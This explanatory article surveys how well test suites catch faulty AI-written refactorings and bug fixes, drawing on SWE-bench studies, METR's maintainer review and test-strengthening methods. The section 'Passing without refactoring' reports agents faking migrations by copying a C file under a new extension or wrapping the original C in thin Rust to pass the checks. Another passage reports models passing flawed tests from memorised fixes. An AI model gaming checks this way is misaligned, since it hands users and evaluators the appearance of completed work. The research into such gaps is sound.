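Most of the models were already old when the study came out in February 2026. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on 2026 models, but two benchmarks measure something similar. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang and colleagues compared the new code with the original on held-out tests. Pass rates ranged from 57.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 79.4%. Edits that stayed in the same language passed in 86.5% of runs.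 Newer models therefore still change behaviour fairly often, at least on these harder tasks, but the figures don't show how many of these faults a project's own tests would miss.

For *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong and colleagues collected 520 attempts at 20 migrations from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit found that 340 attempts had actually replaced the old technology. Of these, 252 failed at least one check in a fixed suite that the researchers had recorded from the original programs, and 88 passed them all. Six AI agents then each spent up to an hour on each of the 88, looking for remaining differences from the original. A difference counted only if the agent showed it with a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version. The agents found at least one such difference in 60 of the 88.

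That makes 312 completed migrations with known faults, and 60 of them (19%) had passed the fixed suite. This is close to Dristi and Dwyer's 22%, but the match may be a coincidence because the tasks and the methods of finding faults differ so much. The fixed suite was very large, averaging more than 6,000 checks per project, so an ordinary project's tests would probably miss more.

Among the changes that passed the tests, 68% of the migrations and about 7% of the small refactorings were faulty. This difference is mainly because so few of the migrations were correct to begin with. At most 28 of the 340 completed migrations (8%) preserved behaviour, compared with about 74% of the refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer analysed.

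### Correct refactorings that fail

Tests can also fail after a refactoring that preserves behaviour, if they depend on the code's internal structure. In the study by Kashiwa and colleagues, 132 of the 135 broken test methods no longer compiled, usually because they used a name or parameter list that had changed. Renaming a class broke 31.2% of the affected test methods, and renaming an attribute broke 26.4%.

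Development environments can prevent many of these breaks by updating the tests along with the code. Kashiwa and colleagues repeated the refactorings in IntelliJ and Eclipse, two popular environments. Of the 135 breaks, both avoided all 111 that came from renaming or moving code, but none of those that came from adding a parameter or changing a type, because someone has to decide what the test should now pass in or expect. The tests are also the evidence that the refactoring preserved behaviour, so a careless edit can remove the check that would have exposed a fault.

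*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls tests "overly narrow" if they enforce details of one implementation and reject other correct solutions. It cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, which found such tests in 35.5% of the tasks that models had failed to solve. For the paper's own benchmark of 170 refactorings, experts reviewed the test suites by hand and removed overly narrow tests.

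### Passing without refactoring

If a test's expected results come from the original program, that program will pass the test without any changes. Adding more such tests can catch more changes in behaviour, but it cannot show whether the refactoring was done.

In *SWE Refactor Bench*, 30 of the 520 runs passed every fixed check but failed the migration audit. Another 252 completed the migration but broke behaviour, and 150 failed both the checks and the audit. Hong and colleagues describe some ways an agent can keep the old program, such as copying a C file and changing only its extension, or writing a thin layer of Rust that passes every call to the original C code.

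The audit consists of specific questions about each project, such as whether the new code really does the work. GPT-5.6 Sol read both versions and answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. Two researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the audit on 140. In 14 of the other 16, the audit's verdict was stricter than theirs.

Some of its verdicts depend on the purpose of the migration. Five of the 30 runs translated cmark, a text-formatting library, from C to Rust almost statement by statement. They failed because they kept C's manual memory management and so gained none of the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust. A team that only wanted to stop maintaining C code might have accepted them.

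Smaller refactorings allow more exact checks. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, describe RefactorForge, which creates refactoring tasks for training a coding model. It combines a project's existing tests with structural tests, which inspect the code itself. For a renamed function, the structural tests check that the new name is in the right file, that the old one is gone, and that the affected calls and imports use the new name. For a moved function, they check that it is in the new file and no longer in the old one.

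RefactorForge makes a reference version of each refactoring with conventional programming tools. It keeps a structural test only if the test fails on the original code and passes on the reference version. This gives a refactoring the same before-and-after evidence as a bug fix, and an agent that returns the code unchanged will fail. A solution must pass the structural tests and the project tests that passed before the change. RefactorForge produced 5,704 tasks from 306 Python projects, and the model GLM 5.3 solved 4,889 of them. After further filtering, Ebrahimi and colleagues used 4,572 of these solutions to train another model, which raised its score on a separate refactoring benchmark from 43% to 61%.

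Model-written refactorings can be unsafe, so the reference versions don't come from a language model. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024) found that some introduce bugs and others don't compile. As a related remedy, it proposes identifying the refactorings in a model's output, redoing them with a development environment, and discarding the model's other edits.

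Structural tests work best when the request almost fully specifies the resulting code, as a rename does. Renames make up 96.4% of RefactorForge's tasks. A structural test for "make this code simpler" would be much harder to write. Structural tests also don't strengthen the check on behaviour. If a program looks up a function by a name stored as text, renaming the function can satisfy every structural test and still break the lookup. The tests will miss this error unless one of the project's own tests runs the lookup, and RefactorForge requires only that a project have at least one passing test.

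## How weak tests accept wrong fixes

Unlike a refactoring, a bug fix or new feature must change how the program behaves, so the tests must distinguish correct new behaviour from incorrect behaviour.

A plausible patch is a code change that passes the tests. A correct patch also does what the request asks for and breaks nothing else. The terms come from automated program repair. Long and Rinard studied tools from this field that kept editing a faulty program until it passed every test.

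Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) recount in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the results were often poor. Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most plausible patches amounted to deleting the functionality in question. Such a patch can pass if the tests check too little. Suppose a shop's program crashes on an expired discount code, and the failing test checks only that the crash is gone. A tool can pass by removing discounts altogether, provided no other test uses a valid code. Also in 2015, Martinez and colleagues judged 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues found the same year that a second test suite, which the tool cannot access, helps to expose incorrect patches.

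### How SWE-bench judges a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, applies the same kind of check to AI models. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request in which developers resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the model's patch:

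- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken existing behaviour.

The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. It never sees the tests, so it can't adjust its code to them as the older repair tools could, but wrong patches can still pass.

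Take the version of the shop's function that leaves out members, and suppose a member complains about paying 5 for shipping on an order of 20. The developers add a fail-to-pass test for that order, and keep the two tests for non-members with totals of 60 and 20. An AI agent submits this fix:

```
def fee(member, total):
    if total >= 50 or (member and total >= 20):
        return 0
    return 5
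```

All three tests pass, but members still pay for shipping on orders below 20.

In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The engineers screened out vague task descriptions, tests that reject correct fixes, and tests that fail because of the machine's setup. These problems all make models look worse than they are, so the screening targeted false rejections. It did not show how many wrong patches the remaining tests accept.

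### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues examined how weak tests accept wrong fixes, using the 877 passing patches from three AI tools. On SWE-bench Verified, CodeStory had scored 62.2%, LearnByInteract 60.2% and OpenHands 53.0%.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers edited as part of the original fix, so a patch can break something that another file tests. Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in each project, leaving out coding style checks and tests that gave inconsistent results. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the extra tests, which lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average. For example, CodeStory's patch for the web framework Django had to store session data in an older format. It failed a test in one of the extra files, apparently because its output was incompatible with Django's existing decoder.

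Wang and colleagues used differential testing to compare each patch with the developers' fix, looking for wrong patches that the developers' tests miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that the existing tests call and that lead to the changed code. It then uses GPT-4o mini to write tests meant to pass on one version and fail on the other, and runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude inconsistent results. They found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

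A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issues didn't include enough detail.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user turned automatic evaluation off, its check also rejected valid points. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted both valid points and points with imaginary coordinates.

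One of the undecided patches was for Matplotlib, a plotting library that crashed when saving certain figures. CodeStory's patch and the developers' patch both stopped the crash. After a user reloads the figure, however, only the developers' version still gives access to the figure's drawing canvas, and nobody had specified which behavior was right.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. The 29.6% is the share of patches that behaved differently, although Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Probe to Generate* as the share that were incorrect.

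### Using wrong patches to find gaps

PatchDiff can write a test only after an agent has produced a patch. *SWE-ABS* and PROBE, the method in *Probe to Generate*, instead create mutants (altered versions) of the developers' fix. Tests that catch the mutants the existing tests miss can then be used to check patches from any agent.

In *SWE-ABS*, GPT-5 first writes new tests from the issue and the developers' fix and tests. It rewrites any new tests that depend on details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Program slicing then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test runs.

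The model then writes altered patches that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the fix. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

*SWE-ABS* applied the new tests to the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 31 December 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

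Slicing contributed little to the drop in scores. GPT-5's first set of tests lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests that run the lines slicing identified as relevant increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests that check for specific mistakes in wrong patches increased it to 14.6.

PROBE makes its wrong versions with 32 conventional mutation rules and by prompting GPT-5 mini for plausible mistakes that the existing tests are likely to miss. At least one of these versions passed the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). GPT-5 mini produced a passing version in 380 tasks, and the conventional rules did so in only 50. The 77% measures how often a deliberate search finds a gap in the tests, not how often agents make these mistakes.

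Li and colleagues examined 77 of these tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 43 of them, the tests used too few inputs. In 15, they did not run a path through the code that the fix had changed, and in 6 they did not cover conditions outside the code, such as a setting that already had a value. The other 13 had weak oracles. In one of these, a fix made Django return page objects instead of plain lists. The test converted each result to a list before checking it, so the check gave the same result for both.

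PROBE keeps a new test only if it meets three conditions:

1. It passes on the developers' fix.
2. It fails on at least one wrong version that survived the original tests.
3. It doesn't depend on how the developers wrote the fix. PROBE renames variables, swaps operands and restructures loops in the fix without changing its behaviour, and the test must pass on every version. A language model also screens the test for such dependence.

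Of 1,316 candidate tests, 1,014 met the last condition, and these cover 211 tasks. Li and colleagues ran them on the patches of ten leading agents from the January 2026 leaderboard, and the agents' scores fell by between 4.2 and 9.0 points. The highest score dropped from 79.2% to 75.0%. In total, the tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 passing patches, or 8.5%.

Another patch from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code is typical of what the new tests caught. Django's `escape()` function converts special characters in text into HTML codes, and `urlize()` later reverses the conversion to process web addresses. The issue was a request to change the format of the codes. The developers updated both functions, but the agent updated only `escape()`, the only one the original test checked. PROBE's test runs text through both functions and checks the final web address.

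### Why the estimates differ

The estimated share of passing patches that are wrong is 8.5% with PROBE, 11.0% in Wang and colleagues' study and 19.8% in *SWE-ABS*. Wang and colleagues studied older tools with much lower scores, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain the gap between *SWE-ABS* and PROBE, because both tested these five agents:

| Agent | Original score | Score with PROBE's tests | Score with *SWE-ABS* tests |
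|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The *SWE-ABS* tests lowered these agents' scores by about 14 points on average, and PROBE's lowered them by about 7. *SWE-ABS* used a stronger model and may have found more mistakes, but its tests may also demand more than the tasks state. A manual inspection found that tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the developers' fix, and *SWE-ABS* reports its main results after correcting those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%) instead of 2,184, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on whether the corrections were good enough.

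The studies also define "wrong" differently. Wang and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if a person could show that it failed the request or broke something. *SWE-ABS* and PROBE count a patch as wrong if it fails a new test that the developers' fix passes, so the developers' choices settle questions that the issue left open. For example, one Django task involved passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The developers converted the password to a string first, but 25 agent patches didn't, so those patches fail if someone has set the password as a number. The original test used only a string. *SWE-ABS* calls these patches wrong, but its summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a strict reader of the issue might call them undecided.

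Li and colleagues checked 66 of the patches that PROBE's tests rejected and judged them invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case. So PROBE's tests probably reject few correct patches, but they miss many wrong ones. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost, an earlier tool for strengthening SWE-bench, on the same ten agents, it rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. If both tools' rejections are sound, at least 444 of the passing patches (11.5%) were wrong.

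For refactorings, existing tests let through roughly a fifth of the known faulty changes. If every patch that failed SWE-bench Verified's original tests was wrong, those tests would have let through about 13% of wrong patches by Wang and colleagues' estimate, 22% by PROBE's and 36% by *SWE-ABS*'s. Some of the failing patches were probably correct, which would make all three shares higher.

### What maintainers would merge

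A patch that passes even a very strong test suite may still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. In a study reported in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR didn't reveal which patches came from a model, and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

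Maintainers disagree about what is good enough to merge, so METR also asked them to review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

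The maintainers rejected patches for three kinds of reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Stronger tests could catch the first two but would miss most quality problems. METR's "half" therefore covers more kinds of fault than the 8.5% to 19.8% figures, which count only patches with wrong behaviour. The reasons also shifted as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more whose only fault was code quality.

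The difference matters to anyone who uses benchmark scores to predict how much work an agent can take over. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means a maintainer's approval. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on the models, since they had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the share may be different for current ones.

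### Correct patches that fail

METR also had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a patch worth merging for only one issue (3.7%). This suggests that false rejections are rare, but METR didn't choose the patches at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a rate as high as 19%.

OpenAI's results in February 2026 were far less favourable. It audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, the tests or description had serious flaws. The most common flaw was overly narrow tests. In a task for the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that names the function differently fails immediately. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests required functionality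 that the description didn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the developers had fixed all three together.

The two findings are compatible. OpenAI examined only tasks that a model often failed and checked whether their tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether particular rejected patches deserved to be merged, and the maintainers in its study turned down a third of the human fixes too.

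Some models pass these flawed tests, possibly because they have memorized the answer. SWE-bench's projects are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later version of Django.

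The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on the benchmark, according to R&D World (2026). If it attempted all 500 tasks, it failed about 22, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. A score that high is weak evidence of how well the model writes correct fixes.

### The benchmarks that replaced it

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. Pro was harder for the agents of the time, but its tests were no stronger. On a sample of 150 Pro tasks, the *SWE-ABS* tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. They rejected at least one previously passing patch in 64.7% of the Pro tasks, according to the *SWE-ABS* conference slides.

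By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July (Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic*, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers cited most often was that the tests check too little, while a review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Other tests are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test of an operator that should return true if a value is not in a list. The test Checks the value 3, which is not in its list, but expects false, so a correct program fails.

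VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a May 2026 audit in which the company Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks three times each and used a language model to judge the patches. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this comparison, and *Auditing DeepSWE* discusses a DeepSWE reference solution that fails its own test.

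Developers now report scores on several newer benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also uses FrontierCode 2.0.

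FrontierCode comes closest to addressing METR's objection. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark combines held-out tests with criteria written by project maintainers, which cover style and project conventions as well as behaviour. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the benchmark's false acceptance rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. If SWE-bench Pro's rate is the 8.5% that Datacurve found, FrontierCode's would be about 1.6%, but Cognition may have measured it differently. Cognition makes the benchmark, so the low error rate is the maker's own figure, as with DeepSWE. An outside audit would need to look for wrong patches among those that passed, as Wang and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified.

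## Strengthening the tests before the change is made

SWE-ABS and PROBE exposed gaps in SWE-bench's tests only after agents had submitted their patches. A team that plans to change its own code can look for the gaps first, while it still has the old program to run. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find everything the change can affect.
2. Measure how well the existing tests check that code.
3. Write tests for the gaps, using the old code.
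4. Confirm that the new tests pass on the old code and fail on mutants of it.
5. Freeze the tests.
6. Change the code.

Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, proposed much the same order for programmers changing code without tests: find the places to change, cover them with tests, and only then edit.

### The steps in practice

For the first step, Feathers looks for an "inflection point", a narrow interface that every effect of the change must pass through. If the checkout page is the only code in the shop that calls the shipping function, tests of the checkout could detect any change in fees that matters. If a monthly report also calls the function directly, a faulty change could corrupt the report without affecting the checkout. The team would then need tests of the report too, or of the function itself.

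In the second step, coverage and mutants show where the tests are weak. For the shop, the three surviving mutants from earlier all alter the condition. Mutating a whole codebase would be slow, so a team can limit the mutants to the area it plans to change. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that conventional rules produced a median of 820 mutants per code change at Google. Allowing only one per line reduced this to 77, and skipping code where mutants are rarely useful to developers reduced it to 7.

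In the third step, the shop adds the tests needed to catch its mutants: non-members with totals of 50 and 49, and a member with a total of 20. The old function returns 0, 5 and 0, and these become the expected values.

The fourth step removes tests that run code without checking it. AI models write many of these. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that followed most of this procedure on a commercial web application with about 19,000 lines of code and no consistent tests. When models wrote unit tests without close guidance, nearly 40% of the tests raised coverage but were ineffective. The team used mutation testing to find these tests, then removed or changed them, and a developer reviewed each round. The resulting suite had 382 tests and 78% branch coverage in the modules with the most logic. The team built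 it in hours and would have expected it to take weeks.

An AI model then refactored the application. It was not allowed to edit the test files, except in rare cases such as a renamed variable. It moved about two thirds of the page-routing layer's code elsewhere. Smolić and colleagues report that this preserved the behaviour the tests check. However, they do not report how many changes the tests missed, and the tests left 22% of the branches untested even in the modules they targeted.

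Frozen tests cause trouble if they depend on details that the refactoring is meant to change, as did the tests that broke in the study by Kashiwa and colleagues. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reports a subtler case from an experiment in which language models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. One test required an `ArrayList`, a particular kind of Java list, and failed when a model harmlessly changed the function to return the general type `List`. A test that a team intends to freeze should therefore call the code through an interface that will survive the refactoring, and check only results that the code's users rely on.

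### Recording what the old program does

The simplest source of new tests is the old program's output. A characterization test records what existing code does now, whether or not that is right. ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's recipe: write an assertion that is sure to fail, let the failure message reveal the actual result, and put that result into the test. For the shipping function, a developer might first write that a non-member's fee on an order of 50 is `None`. The test fails and reports that the function returned 0, so the developer corrects it:

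```
def test_nonmember_at_50():
    assert fee(False, 50) == 0
```

Starting with a wrong value also shows that the test is able to fail.

A snapshot test does the same with a larger output, such as a whole web page or file. This one compares 202 fees with a file that the old function produced:

```
def test_fee_snapshot():
    lines = [f"{m} {t} {fee(m, t)}"
             for m in (True, False) for t in range(101)]
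    assert "\n".join(lines) == open("old_fees.txt").read()
```

The strengthened tests reject every wrong function among the eighty that passed the shop's first two tests. They would still accept the condition `total > 49`, which is right for whole numbers but wrongly gives free shipping to an order of 49.50.

EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, records results automatically. It searches for calls that raise coverage and writes the observed results into the tests as expected values. For a Java version of the shipping function, it could produce these two assertions:

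```
assertEquals(0, Shop.fee(false, 3117));
assertEquals(5, Shop.fee(false, -8));
```

Together they reach full line and branch coverage, so a search guided only by coverage could stop there without trying 50. This may partly explain why, in the study by Gomes and colleagues, EvoSuite's suites caught fewer planted refactoring faults than suites written by people.

*RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) uses a system of AI agents to refactor Java programs one class at a time. Before any refactoring begins, EvoSuite generates tests from the original program. An agent then runs these and the developers' own tests on the refactored class. If a test fails, the agent sends a summary of the error to the agent that writes the code, which can try again up to 20 times. If the class still fails, the system keeps the original. Across eight projects, the median test pass rate was 90% with GPT-4o,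 compared with 44.5% when a single agent had one attempt. The repeated feedback explains some of that difference, so the 90% partly measures how well the agents can satisfy tests whose failures they see.

Language models can also write tests that record a program's existing behaviour. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined tests for 24 Java projects and found that the expected results that models wrote, like EvoSuite's, mainly captured what the program did, but had more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's.

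There is some evidence that models write better tests before a refactoring than after it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (March 2026), Haroon, Khan and Gulzar had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs, and kept only the programs on which every test passed. They then edited the programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or adding an empty `else`, and asked the models to write new tests from scratch. Of the new tests, 79% passed, and branch coverage fell from 76% to 69%. Adding an unused parameter reduced the average suite from 13 tests to 8. The pass rate ranged from 56% for Nemotron-3-Nano to 91% for GPT-5 Mini.

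Some of the drop in the pass rate comes from how Haroon and colleagues selected programs. They discarded every program whose first suite contained a failure, so a second suite for the same unedited programs would probably also have scored below 100%. The fall in coverage is less affected by this selection. Some of the edits, such as comments that misdescribe the code, were stranger than a real refactoring, and stronger models have come out since.

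Even if newer models show no such drop, a team should record its tests before refactoring, so that the expected values don't come from the new code.

### Rules and relations

Other tests take their expected results from a general rule. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for many inputs, and a tool generates the inputs. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule that members always ship free becomes:

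```
@given(total=st.integers(0, 1000))
def test_members_ship_free(total):
    assert fee(True, total) == 0
```

This test checks the function against a clause of the requirement, so it could expose a bug in the old function as well as in the new one. It kills the mutant that lacks the membership condition as soon as the tool generates a total below 50.

Random inputs can still miss a boundary. If a second property is that non-members ship free on any total from 50 to 1,000, then 100 whole numbers drawn uniformly from that range have only about a 10% chance of including 50, where the faulty rewrite fails. A generator should therefore also include the ends of the range.

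*Teralizer* (2025) converts ordinary unit tests into property-based ones. In its example, a test checks that the absolute value of 0 is 0. If a mutant changes the condition "at least 0" to "equal to 0", the function returns negative results for positive numbers, but the test still passes. A version that tries several inputs on the same path catches the fault. To avoid slowing the suite unnecessarily, a team can keep only the converted tests that kill a mutant the original tests missed.

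Property-based tests complement ordinary unit tests but can't replace them. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* summarises a study by Ravi and Coblenz of 40 Python projects, in which the two kinds of test together detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests detected 1,365 of these and property-based tests only 467, although each property-based test was about 50 times as effective as a unit test. Running the property-based tests for longer would have added little, because 96% of the mutants they found were detected within the first 350 inputs.

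A property-based test can't catch a wrong result if it gets the expected result from the code it checks. Suppose the shop's code stores the free-shipping threshold in a constant, and the test uses that same constant to calculate the expected fee. If an agent changes the constant to 60, the actual and expected fees change together, and the test passes for every input. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* found this flaw in the tests of a deployed air traffic control simulator. A mutation made the holding pattern, the loop that a waiting aircraft flies, 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty function. When the author, Canedo, took the expected width from published flight procedures instead, the tests killed 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. All the measurements come from this one simulator, so they don't show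 how common the mistake is.

A metamorphic test checks a relation between two outputs and needs no expected value for either. For example, adding items to an order should never raise the shipping fee:

```
@given(st.booleans(), st.integers(0, 1000), st.integers(0, 1000))
def test_adding_items_never_raises_fee(member, total, extra):
    assert fee(member, total + extra) <= fee(member, total)
```

This test fails if somebody swaps the two return values. However, all eighty functions that passed the shop's first two tests also pass this one, because each charges 5 below some threshold and 0 above it. Metamorphic tests are more useful for programs such as route planners, whose correct output is hard to work out. Closing a road, for instance, should never make the best route shorter.

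Such relations can come from the specification alone. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) describes a method in which a language model derives the relations before it is given the program, and uses the program only to turn them into test code. This is unusual, since 75% of the 20 methods the paper reviews for writing oracles with language models include the program in the prompt. Including it makes it easy for the model to copy the program's mistakes.

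### Starting from a fault that engineers fear

Engineers often know which kind of mistake would do the most damage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes ACH, a tool that turns such a worry into tests. Meta used it on Android apps between October and December 2024 to guard against privacy faults. It works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a concern in plain text, such as an earlier bug that exposed private data.
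2. A language model rewrites a class so that it contains a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant only if it builds and passes the existing tests, which means that the current suite would miss the bug.
3. The model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original, and ACH discards those it considers equivalent.
4. The model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.
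5. ACH runs the test to check that it does both, and that it passes on the original every time.
6. An engineer reviews the test and decides whether to add it.

ACH generated 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes. Of these mutants, 9,095 built and passed the existing tests, and 4,660 of those remained after the equivalence check. ACH produced 571 tests from the remaining mutants. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them.

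Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They considered only 36% relevant to privacy, but accepted many others because those tests ran untested code or checked an awkward special case. According to Meta, engineers valued evaluating tests without having to write them. The acceptance rate was 90% for Messenger and 56% for WhatsApp, which may reflect different habits in the two teams. Acceptance means that engineers thought the tests worth keeping, which is weaker evidence than a count of real regressions caught.

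Equivalent mutants do little harm here because they never lead to a test and no engineer has to look at them. The check in step 3 only saves computing time. Many of the equivalent mutants were the original code with an added comment that it contained a bug.

### Tests written to fail

Every test from ACH passes on the current code. Harman and colleagues call such a test a hardening test because it protects against faults in later changes. It can't reveal an existing bug. A catching test, by contrast, fails on a proposed change and reveals a fault in it before the change goes into use. The team then has to fix the code or discard the test.

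*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial of catching tests on changes to Meta's backend systems that another tool had flagged as high-risk. The team generated the tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the proposed change as a mutant of the old code and asks a model for a test that tells the two apart. In the other, a model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, the model adds the corresponding bug to the old code and writes a test to catch it. The test-generation tool then runs these tests on the proposed change.

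With the second method, the model might infer that the rewrite of the shipping function is meant to tidy the code, and list a shifted threshold as a risk. It would then write a test for a non-member with a total of 50, which the old function passes and the rewrite fails.

The trial compared both methods with hardening tests that tools had generated from the old code without seeing the change:

| Method | Tests generated | Tests that passed on the old code and failed on the change | Changes with at least one such test |
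|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening, any test that passes | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening, with ACH | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Catching, change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Catching, from inferred risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most of these failures are false alarms, because most changes are supposed to alter something. Using fixed rules and a group of language models to help sort the failures reduced the human reviewers' work by about 70%. For example, a failure is probably a false alarm if the test depends on a private method. If the change is meant to refactor the code, the rules treat any specific difference in behaviour as a sign of a real bug.

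Over about six weeks in autumn 2025, the team picked out promising failures and contacted 41 engineers about them. The engineers confirmed eight as real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Of the other four, two led to defensive fixes, and in two cases the author abandoned the change.

A check that is right one time in five would be intolerable if it blocked changes automatically. Becker and colleagues only asked engineers a question, such as whether they expected a value to change from true to false, and engineers needed a few minutes at most to dismiss a false alarm. The trial doesn't show how many bugs the tests missed. Catching tests also can't replace strengthening the suite beforehand, because they are available only after someone has written the change, and a person has to interpret each failure.

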